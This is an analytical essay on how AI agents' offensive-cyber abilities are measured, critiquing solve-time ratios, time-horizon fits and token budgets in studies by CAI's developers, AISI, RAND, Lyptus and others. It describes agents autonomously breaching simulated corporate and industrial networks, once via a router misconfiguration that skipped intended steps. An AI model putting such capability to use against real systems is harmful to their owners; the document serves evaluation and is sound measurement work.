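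This error affects a comparison of language models in *CAI*. On miscellaneous challenges, GPT-4o solved six and was 23 times as fast as people, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved eight and was 13 times as fast. On challenges that involve taking control of a program, a Qwen model solved one and was 44 times as fast as people, while Claude solved four and was 11 times as fast. *CAI* treats the high ratios as possible signs of specialised strength, but they could just as easily mean that the weaker models solved only the quick challenges. Comparing times on challenges that both models solved would help settle this.

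### Attempts that run out of time

When an agent fails to solve a task within the time limit, the evaluator knows only that its solve time would have been longer than the attempt. Statisticians call this a censored observation. SC Media describes an investigation in which an AI agent worked for an hour and made about 500 tool calls without finding a weakness that a human analyst found in about five minutes. The analyst was therefore at least 12 times as fast. Recording the agent's time as exactly 60 minutes would understate its solve time, and leaving the attempt out would hide the failure.

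A curve of the share of challenges solved by time t correctly accounts for failed attempts. If every attempt has the same time limit, the evaluator counts the attempts that succeeded by time t and divides by the total number of attempts. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour of the 2025 Airbnb contest, so its curve reached 43%. It solved only two more over the next two days, which raised the curve to 50%, and its rank fell from fourth to 39th. A mean solve time could not show that Claude had almost stopped making progress.

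Some attempts end early for other reasons, such as a crash. The Kaplan–Meier method handles these by counting each attempt only while it is running. Suppose one of ten attempts succeeds at 5 minutes, two crash at 10 minutes and one succeeds at 20. The share still unsolved is 9/10 after the first success. Seven attempts are running just before the second success, so the share falls to 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. The estimated success rate within 20 minutes is therefore 23%, compared with the observed 20%.

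This works if the attempts that stopped would have been as likely to succeed later as those that continued. That is probably true of attempts cut off by a server crash, but not of attempts where the agent gave up because it had run out of ideas, so evaluators should normally count those as failures for the rest of the time allowed.

### Expected time to success

An agent that fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so

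expected time to success = mean attempt time / p

The mean must include failed attempts. The same formula can be written as

expected time = s + f × (1 − p)/p

where s is the mean length of a successful attempt and f the mean length of a failed one. If successes take 10 minutes, failures take 30 and p is 0.25, the agent should expect to spend 10 + 30 × 3 = 100 minutes.

The formula assumes that retries are independent and equally likely to succeed. That is doubtful when an agent fails because it lacks some knowledge, since it will probably fail the same way again. Agent A's 245 minutes per solved task is therefore not its expected time on any one of the ten tasks, because it may never solve the eight it failed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, found that results varied greatly from run to run, so retries are worth making. But an evaluator should estimate p separately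 for each task.

The result also depends on the time limit. Suppose an agent solves a task in 10 minutes on 30% of attempts and fails on the rest, however long it runs. With a 60-minute limit, its mean attempt takes 45 minutes and its expected time to success is 150 minutes. Cutting the limit to 15 minutes reduces these to 13.5 and 45 minutes.

### An agent that became slower and quicker

CAI's developers used this formula in a 2026 paper, *Cybersecurity AI: A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense*. They tested whether strategic advice would help an agent break into a practice computer through Shellshock, a well-known flaw from 2014. Their software used the agent's log to map possible attack routes and calculated the best strategies for an attacker and a defender on that map. A language model then summarised the results, and the software added the summary to the agent's instructions,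 repeating the whole process about every 80 tool calls.

The agent had 40 minutes per attempt. It succeeded in two of 15 attempts (13.3%) without advice and six of 14 (42.9%) with advice. With advice, the mean attempt lengthened from 16.7 to 20.2 minutes, but the expected time to success fell from 126 to 47 minutes. A third version, which used fixed rules to write the summary, succeeded in three of 15 attempts and had an expected time to success of 112.5 minutes.

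The advised agent's mean attempt took 21% longer, but by expected time the agent was 2.7 times as fast. Each success cost $0.12 with advice and $2.71 without, a 23-fold difference. The paper attributes the high cost without advice to more tool calls, which made each exchange with the model more expensive.

It isn't clear which attempts the mean times cover. The results table gives them as averages for all tests, but the text describes them as the durations of successful tests. If they include failures, the failed attempts without advice must have lasted at most about 19 minutes on average, less than half the 40 minutes allowed. If they cover only successes and the failures used the full time, the second formula gives about 277 minutes without advice and 74 with it. Advice would then have made the agent 3.8 times as fast, instead of 2.7 times.

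The small number of successes is a bigger problem. With three successes instead of two, the expected time without advice would have been 84 minutes instead of 126. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p ≈ 0.11 for the difference between two successes in 15 without advice and six in 14 with it, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. The experiment also used a single target, so it provides little evidence of how much advice would help on others.

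### CAI against human first bloods

*CAI* reports a much larger advantage over people. On 18 Hack The Box challenges, the agent took 41.5 minutes in total, while the human first-blood times add up to almost ten days, a ratio of 346. On 11 machines the ratio was 0.59. The table captions define the ratio as CAI's time divided by the human time, but the figures are human time divided by CAI's time. This matches the captions' other note, that values above 1 mean CAI was faster. On a machine called Alert, for example, CAI took 5,174 seconds and the first human 2,373, and the table gives 0.46. The 0.59 for the 11 machines therefore means that CAI took about 1.7 times as long as the humans, not 59% of their time as the stated definition would imply.

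The ratio of 346 comes mostly from three forensics and reverse-engineering challenges, which make up 95% of the total human time. All three are labelled Very Easy, yet their first-blood times are 116, 55.4 and 55.4 hours, with the last two exactly one minute apart. Two easy challenges are unlikely to have each taken the fastest people more than two days of work, and almost exactly the same amount. Probably nobody was working on them for most of that period, and one person then submitted both flags. Without these three challenges, the ratio falls to 20. The median of the 18 individual ratios, which a few extreme values hardly affect, is about 4.5.

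The paper's claim that CAI was "up to 3,600×" faster than humans seems to come from one of the two 55-hour challenges, where the ratio is 3,558. The game-theory paper repeats the claim. At the other extreme, a person solved one challenge in 10 seconds, barely long enough to open the file, so they may have seen the solution before.

The same three challenges inflate the paper's overall claim that CAI was 11 times as fast as people across 54 tasks. Leaving them out reduces the ratio to about 4. The human time for robotics is exactly three and a half days, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement, and leaving that out as well lowers the ratio to 1.4. The paper's claim that people cost 156 times as much as CAI has the same flaw, because it multiplies human time by an hourly wage and so includes wages for days when perhaps nobody was working.

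The developers also chose the best combination of model and agent design for each of the 54 tasks. They selected the fastest person too, so the selection wasn't one-sided, but the resulting times show what CAI could do at its best, not what a user would get from one fixed setup. The Hack The Box tables list a CAI time for every task, so they show no failures, and people helped the agent with some tasks.

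CAI also worked on many of these tasks after the race between human players had ended. The test lasted a week and Hack The Box releases about one machine a week, so at least nine of the 11 machines were probably available before the test began. Published solutions may have helped CAI, especially since it can search the web. This is perhaps less of a concern for the machines, because at least some of them were still active. CAI rose into the top 30 in Spain during the test, and retired machines earn no points.

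CAI's developers consider the machines a more realistic test because people compete harder for them. CAI beat the first-blood time on only one of the 11, BigBang, by 20 minutes. On the median machine, the winning human was about 2.4 times as fast as CAI. The developers argue that CAI could have solved all the machines in parallel within six hours, compared with 16 hours for the best humans. But the 16 hours adds up first-blood times by different people, who could also have worked in parallel. The longest machine took CAI 5 hours 56 minutes and the fastest human 6 hours 16 minutes, so if both worked in parallel, they would finish at nearly the same time.

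### An early lead at the Dragos contest

The October 2025 contest that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe gives a fairer comparison because CAI and the human teams worked on the same new challenges at the same time. Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, ran the 48-hour contest, which had more than 1,000 teams and 34 challenges. CAI started slowly, partly because people had to fetch its challenges and submit its flags, but it led between the seventh and eighth hours.

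CAI reached 10,000 points after 5.42 hours, a rate of 1,846 points an hour. The five teams that finished ahead of it averaged 1,347, so CAI scored 37% faster. But one of those five took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points. Compared with the other four, CAI was 18% faster, and it reached 10,000 points only ten minutes before the fastest of them, a lead of about 3%.

CAI finished sixth with 32 challenges solved, one fewer than each of the top three teams. It stopped after 24 hours and lost points for using every available hint. The fourth- and fifth-place teams had the same score as CAI before hint deductions but reached it later, so CAI might have finished fourth without those deductions. More time might not have helped much. CAI solved its last challenge after 20.3 hours and failed at the remaining two, even with human assistance on one of them, and nobody solved the other.

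Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report that CAI scored 176 points an hour between hours 7 and 48, compared with 245 for the leading human teams. CAI's average includes 24 hours when it was switched off. Between hours 7 and 24, CAI averaged about 424 points an hour and the top five about 318. The 176 figure is therefore weak evidence that agents slow down in long contests, though CAI might have scored little on the second day even if it had kept running, because only two hard challenges were left.

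### Token budgets on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids many of the problems of timing agents in minutes by limiting their tokens instead. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The attack on the corporate network has 32 steps, and the one on the industrial control system has seven. AISI counts the steps an agent completes, so an attempt that runs out of tokens after ten steps scores higher than one that stops after two, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would count both as failures.

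With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) completed 9.8. Because the token budget was the same, the increase can't be explained by faster servers or by an evaluator letting the model run longer.

Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million also increased performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The relationship was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. If an agent completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 15 with 100 million, it would need about a billion to reach 20. An attacker can therefore get further without extra skill, but each additional step takes more tokens than the last. Scores and time horizons are hard to interpret without knowing the token budget.

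The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The later steps would take roughly 48 minutes each, compared with 16 for the earlier ones, so the attempt covered a smaller share of the human hours than of the steps. The human estimate is uncertain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives about twenty hours for a 32-step corporate network that appears to be the same one. Newer models have completed that range.

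The most recent models in AISI's study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps on the industrial range, and none completed more than three.

### The same challenges, retested with agents

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), RAND, a US research organisation, compared people and agents on the same challenges. It randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and the comparison excludes everyone who failed.

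RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person supplied simple prompts containing no meaningful security knowledge and occasionally dealt with an unresponsive process. The human participants had up to eight hours, so anyone who worked for the full time and failed has a censored solve time of more than eight hours. The agents were therefore more than eight times as fast as those participants, but the exact ratio is unknown.

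Using the same challenges rules out one common explanation for faster solving, that newer tasks are easier. It also removes the effect of a growing pool of competitors. But the 2026 models were newer and also ran commands themselves instead of advising a person through a chat window, and RAND's result doesn't show how much each change contributed. An evaluator could separate the two effects by running one of the 2025 models in Claude Code and by giving new participants the 2026 models as chatbots.

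Reusing challenges can also give later agents an advantage. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Evaluators need to restore the target to its original state before every attempt, or a later agent's time will cover only part of the task. Solutions could also leak between tests. The agents have saturated the set of challenges. RAND suggests making the tests more realistic by adding defenders who detect and respond to attacks, but the agent's time would then depend partly on the defenders' skill.

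## From human solve times to time horizons

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it solves with a stated probability, where length is the time people take to complete the task. The model itself might need two minutes or three hours for such a task. Measuring tasks in human time puts models from different years on one scale, regardless of how fast each runs.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used 170 tasks in software and AI research and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. Other researchers soon applied the method to hacking.

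### From successes and failures to a doubling time

Evaluators first give every task a human time. They then run a model on all the tasks and record which ones it solves. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve describes the decline:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as human time increases. The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to place students' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. METR adapted it by using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. A fitting program finds the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

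Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 16 minutes and b = 1:

| Human time of task | 1 min | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The model's 50% horizon is 16 minutes and its 80% horizon is 4 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b). With b = 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 16 minutes but the 80% horizon would fall to 1 minute, so horizons at different thresholds aren't interchangeable.

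The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. If a model released ten months later has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months. With more than two models, evaluators fit a straight line and take the doubling time from its slope.

A time horizon holds only under the conditions of the test. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's suite.

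### Six minutes in July 2025

Peters, a software engineer who paid for the work himself, ran nine models on 552 tasks from five datasets. Two datasets contain 362 short terminal commands, and the other three contain 190 CTF challenges. Only Cybench's 40 challenges, 7% of the tasks, had recorded human times, which were first-blood times. Peters estimated the rest, with more help from a language model on longer tasks, and used Cybench's times as reference points for the other CTF challenges.

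In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software. He also found that the cyber horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019. Peters agreed with a reader that the speed of first-blood teams could explain much of the gap with software. Any such bias would extend beyond Cybench, because he had anchored his other CTF estimates to the same times.

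The test conditions probably lowered the horizon too. Each model had one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, which may be too few for any model to finish a challenge that takes people several hours. There were also few long tasks to fit the curve to, since about 84% of the tasks came from datasets with nothing longer than ten minutes. A small model, o4-mini, came out slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Peters thinks chance is the most likely reason.

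The evidence for the early end of the trend is weaker still. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue a text, so Peters gave them zero on every CTF challenge without running them. A line that passes through six minutes in June 2025 and doubles every five months puts GPT-2's horizon in November 2019 at about three hundredths of a second. Peters's shortest tasks take half a second, so the study had no task short enough to confirm that horizon.

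### Ten professionals in place of first bloods

Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, then planned a larger study. All the long tasks in the first study had come from CTFs, so they added CVE-Bench and CyberGym, two benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities. They planned to run each task three to five times instead of once, and to pay a security expert for time estimates, which they would reconcile with first-blood times where those existed.

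According to Peters in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the study became the first publication of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of this work. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered to pay professionals to contribute real task times. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the resulting dataset has 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive-security professionals. Professional judgment had thus replaced the winning team's time as the main measure. The word "estimates" suggests that at least some tasks still have no measured solve time.

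Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizons, at 3.1 and 3.2 hours, both above the two trend lines.

Much of the difference between the 9.8-month doubling time and Peters's earlier five months comes from where each study places GPT-2, the first model in both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds in the Lyptus data, about 900 times the value that Peters's trend implies. That higher starting point leaves fewer doublings over the same years, which is enough on its own to roughly double a doubling time measured since 2019. The rate since 2024 is more useful for judging current progress because it doesn't depend on how long people take to type a terminal command.

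Joining the two studies into one series would also be a mistake. The combined series would show the time horizon rising 32-fold, from six minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026, or five doublings in eight months. At Lyptus's rate, it would rise by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. The remaining factor of 12 must come mostly from the new human times, the new tasks and the larger budgets, and partly from the two newest models being above the trend.

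The token budget alone can have a large effect on the measured horizon. Lyptus normally allowed two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a gain that large would take about ten months. An evaluator who gave newer models larger budgets could therefore report rapid progress even if the models had barely improved.

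Lyptus takes this result as a sign that it is still underestimating the rate of progress, but a result from one model can't show that. If ten million tokens multiplied every model's horizon by 3.4, the trend line would move up without getting steeper. The estimated rate would rise only if newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and AISI reports that they do.

### AISI's two doubling times

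AISI's estimates rely more on measured human times than Peters's do. Its suite contains self-contained tasks such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It gave every model a simple agent program and 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, at both the 50% and the 80% threshold. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It published both figures in May 2026. The horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

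The November and February estimates probably cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up between those months. If both had started in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the November rate would imply 1.75 doublings by the time of that estimate, and the February rate would imply 3.6 doublings by three months later. Nearly two doublings in three months is hard to believe. More likely, the November estimate included older models from a slower period, much as Lyptus's longer trend does.

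AISI checked whether the 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated METR's doubling time for software over the same period, at the same 80% threshold, and got 4.2 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released later, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* finds a similar jump without using human times. It combines the scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 is two to three months ahead. An error in AISI's human times is therefore less likely to have produced the jump.

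### When the human times are wrong

All these horizons depend on the human times behind them, and the effect of an error can be worked out from the curve. Let t be the time a competent professional would need and r the time in the evaluator's records, and suppose that

r = k × t^γ

Substituting this into the logistic formula gives

P = 1 / (1 + (r / (k × h^γ))^(b/γ))

The curve keeps its shape, but the horizon becomes k × h^γ instead of h.

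If γ = 1, every recorded time is wrong by the same factor. If first-blood teams are always three times as fast as professionals, for example, every model's horizon is a third of what it should be. The whole trend line moves down without changing its slope, so the doubling time is still correct. This may be one reason the studies disagree much more about horizons than about the recent pace. Palisade's horizon estimate from contest data, about one hour in spring 2025, was ten times Peters's.

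If the error grows or shrinks with task length, the recorded doubling time does change, and equals the true doubling time divided by γ. Suppose elite teams have a larger advantage on harder tasks, so that γ = 0.8, and k = 1 with times in minutes. A task that takes a professional 10 minutes then has a recorded time of 6.3 minutes, and a 320-minute task has a recorded time of 101 minutes. If a model's true horizon rises from 10 to 320 minutes in 25 months, it doubles five times, or once every 5 months. The recorded horizon rises from 6.3 to 101 minutes, so it doubles only four times, or once every 6.25 months.

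Nobody has measured γ for CTF tasks, and it could also be above 1. Teams often finish easy challenges before starting hard ones, so the recorded times for hard challenges may be inflated more. With γ = 1.2, a true doubling time of 5 months would appear as 4.2 months.

Mixing sources of human time causes a similar problem. In Peters's data, the times for the shortest tasks are estimates of ordinary working speed, while the times for long tasks come from elite teams. If elite teams take a third as long as a professional would, the measured growth in time horizon is 1.6 doublings too low as models progress from the short tasks to the long ones. At five months per doubling, that is about eight months of progress.

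Random errors push the other way. Some tasks have recorded times that are far too long, perhaps because no team opened them for a day, and such tasks collect among the longest in a suite. Strong models solve them easily, which makes their horizons look longer than they are. At the short end, some recorded times are too short by accident, which makes weak models look even weaker. The distance between weak and strong models therefore stretches, and progress appears faster. If random error accounts for a fifth of the variance in the logarithms of the recorded times, a true 5-month doubling appears as about 4 months. (This assumes that the errors and the logarithms of the true times both follow a normal distribution.)

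Human times can also drift from year to year. Krell found that first-blood times on Hack The Box fell by about 16.5% a year. If an evaluator kept adding new contest tasks for new models, and human times for tasks of the same difficulty fell at that rate, a 5.7-month doubling time would appear to be 6.5 months. This drift is small compared with the growth in the models' horizons, and a suite with fixed tasks and fixed times avoids it.

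### Whether long tasks are hard for models

The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. For example, one agent spent an hour failing to find a weakness that a human analyst found in five minutes.

Peters's fit statistics modestly support the assumption that human solve time predicts model success. For each model he reports McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if human time predicts success no better than the model's average success rate, and 1 if it predicts every result perfectly. His values run from 0.25 to 0.40, which researchers generally consider good for this statistic. But his tasks range from half-second commands to day-long challenges, and models solve many of the commands and few of the day-long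 challenges. Human time could therefore produce these values by separating terminal commands from CTF challenges, even if it were a poor guide to which CTF challenges were harder. He also reports an R² of 0.94, but this measures how closely seven models' horizons follow a straight line over time, so it doesn't test the assumption.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, test it more directly. They first estimate how difficult each task is for AI, using only the record of which models solved it. Their formula resembles the one above, but it omits human times and gives each task its own difficulty and steepness. They then compare the difficulties with human times. On METR's 170 tasks, difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.

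With that relationship, they could predict human times for other benchmarks from model results alone. On Cybench, the predictions correlated less well with the recorded first-solve times (R² = 0.45), but 92.3% of them were between half and twice the recorded time.

These two results are easier to reconcile if the tasks had fairly similar solve times. Across Cybench's full 747-to-1 range, predictions that were nearly always within a factor of two would give a much higher R². Liu and colleagues left out every task that no model solved, because they couldn't estimate its difficulty reliably, and most of those tasks were probably long. The exclusion also removes the tasks that people solve quickly but no model can solve, which would count most against the assumption. In a benchmark of 40 tasks, 92.3% can only mean 12 of 13, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39.

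The close match on Cybench is also odd because METR's human times come from people who know the field but haven't seen the task, while Cybench's come from winning teams. If winning teams are several times faster than the people METR timed, predictions on METR's scale should have been several times too long. They weren't, so either the winners' advantage is smaller than it seems, or hacking tasks are easier for models than software tasks of the same human length. Peters found the opposite of the second possibility, though his cap on tool calls may have caused part of his tenfold gap between hacking and software.

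Liu and colleagues also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate how long an expert would need for each Cybench task. The models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently gave times longer than the recorded ones. Liu and colleagues count this as an error, but the longer estimates could be partly correct, since the recorded times came from winning teams.

*BRIDGE* reproduces METR's exponential trend, with a 50% horizon that doubles about every six months. This result is not fully independent of METR's, since METR's human times calibrate the scale, and it mostly concerns software and office work. The method could also mislead where nobody has timed people. It would infer a long "human" time from models' failures, even for a task that people do quickly. The results would then seem to confirm that long tasks are hard for AI, when the tasks were only labeled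 long because models failed them.

### Models that have stopped failing

Fitting a logistic curve can't give a reliable time horizon unless the model fails some tasks. The longest task in AISI's suite takes experts 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

Six tasks are too few to show how far a model's time horizon extends beyond them. Suppose they are a random sample of tasks that take people about ten hours. A model that can solve only 61% of all such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six. With b = 1, that success rate corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 15 hours, while a success rate of 99% corresponds to about 990 hours. Six successes are consistent with both. More attempts at the same six tasks wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty is about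 other tasks of that length. AISI also had only a few human times for each of the six, so the lengths of these longest tasks are uncertain too.

AISI keeps the token cap partly because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But failures under the cap may reflect the cap more than the difficulty of the task. When AISI removed it, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt. Near the top of the suite, then, the horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. It is fair to compare models on this, but it is different from the longest task they can do.

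Longer tasks are the obvious remedy. AISI already had two cyber ranges, but it left them out of its horizon estimates because two tasks are too few to fit a curve. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved the 32-step corporate network in six of ten attempts. AISI estimates that an expert would need 14 hours to solve it, so this result alone would suggest a 50% horizon somewhat above 14 hours. But that figure would rest on one network with no defenders, an estimated human time, and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap in the suite.

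Harder ranges have not stayed unsolved for long either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected company network with no deliberately planted route in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Results like these show that the time horizon has passed the task, but give little idea by how much.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. That is about 29 times the token cap in AISI's suite. For GPT-6 Astra, the median time was 42.6 hours. Reading these agent times as time horizons would make the slower model look almost three times as capable as the faster one.

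A fault in the range's router configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, as Help Net Security also reports. An expert who estimated the human solve time from the intended design would have counted work that the models skipped, making the time horizon too long. Evaluators need to time people on the network as it was built and check that the people and the models took comparable routes.

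That makes long tasks slow and expensive to prepare. Timing three experts on each of ten 40-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours of skilled work. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and models solved it the first time AISI used it. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' time horizon would have slightly more than doubled in those five months.

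## Dating when a capability first appears

AISI can't estimate a reliable time horizon from a perfect score on Zero Energy, but it can record when a model first achieved that score. Calendar measures like this don't use human solve times, so errors in first-blood records don't affect them.

The simplest measure is the date when any AI system first solves a task. An evaluator can also measure the time from the task's publication to that date, or from that date until a cheaper or openly released model also solves it.

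The interval from publication is easy to misread because it depends partly on when the challenge was published. Suppose agents first become able to solve a certain kind of challenge in January 2026. A challenge of that kind from January 2022 then has an interval of 48 months, and one from December 2025 has an interval of one month. Plotted against publication date, these intervals would fall steeply, although the capability appeared on a single date. The interval is more useful for comparing challenges published at about the same time.

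### Between the last failure and the first success

Evaluators notice a capability only when they test for it. If every model fails a task in January and one succeeds in July, the evaluator knows only that the capability appeared at some point in those six months.

For Zero Energy, even the start of that period is unclear. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure places the capability between two models, but AISI had not tested any models on the range before. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. The model was out by September, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), and AISI published its result at the start of December. Dates based on the same model could therefore differ by up to four months.

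Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. If AISI had finished building the range in September, GPT-6 Astra would probably have solved it then.

AISI's record for its hardest single challenges goes back further. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts a year later. The exact percentage is less certain than the improvement, because Digital Today reported a score of 68.6% for Mythos Preview on the hardest tasks when AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

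The April 2025 date also depends on how many tokens AISI let models use. In its published expert-level results, which start with models from August 2025, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In its long-running results on easier tasks, it allowed 2.5 million. If the tests before April 2025 used the lower limit, a model might have succeeded earlier with a higher one.

The date when a capability first appears also depends on whether a chart uses test dates or release dates. AISI's chart for easier tasks begins with models from November 2022, before the institute existed, so it must use release dates. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a capability first found in a 2026 test can then be dated to 2024.

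### The first completion of The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate network, has a better-documented history than most tests. These are the main dates in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, which averages 16 steps and never finishes |
| 30 March | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that no public model has finished |
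| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, which finishes in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Mid-May | AISI reports that a newer version finishes in 6 of 10 |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, releases Kimi K3 |
| 23 July | Evaluators report that Kimi K3 finishes in 1 of 10 |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights |

*Sovereign by necessity?* describes the NCSC statement without naming the network, but the progress it reports matches AISI's figures for The Last Ones.

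The second and third dates show that the first model with this capability was announced within an eight-day period, but not that the capability first appeared then. It may have existed before 30 March, because the NCSC was describing public models and Anthropic must have had a working version of Mythos Preview before announcing it.

More attempts can also make the date earlier, much as more competitors lower a first-blood time. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts suggests a rate of about 10%. At that rate, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that all ten would fail, in which case a later model would have been the first openly released model to finish.

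A model that fails every attempt may still be able to finish. Opus 4.6 had ten attempts, and a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten in 5% of such tests. The difference between its zero completions and Mythos Preview's three could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.21). The average number of steps completed, 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger. Both models had 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more. A larger budget might also have let Opus 4.6 finish, which would move the first completion back to a model from February.

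The count for a single model can also change. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts, while AISI reported three of ten in its May post.

How long openly released models took to catch up depends on which events and models are compared. Kimi K3's release on 16 July came 100 days, or 3.3 months, after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. Counting to the deadline for releasing the weights gives 3.6 months. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average. That is much closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview, and counting from Opus 4.6 makes the lag about five months. Kimi K3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview's success rate.

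### Cooling Tower and later firsts

A model first completed Cooling Tower, the seven-step attack on an industrial control system, slightly later. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI cautioned that its failure didn't show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version then completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported this first completion in mid-May.

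Both versions had the same product name, so a chart that plots Mythos Preview at its announcement date would put the Cooling Tower success in early April, although the version AISI had at that time couldn't solve it. Evaluators should therefore record the exact version they tested and the date they received it.

By July, four publicly released closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and control access, had finished The Last Ones. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, so there were few firsts left to record on the range.

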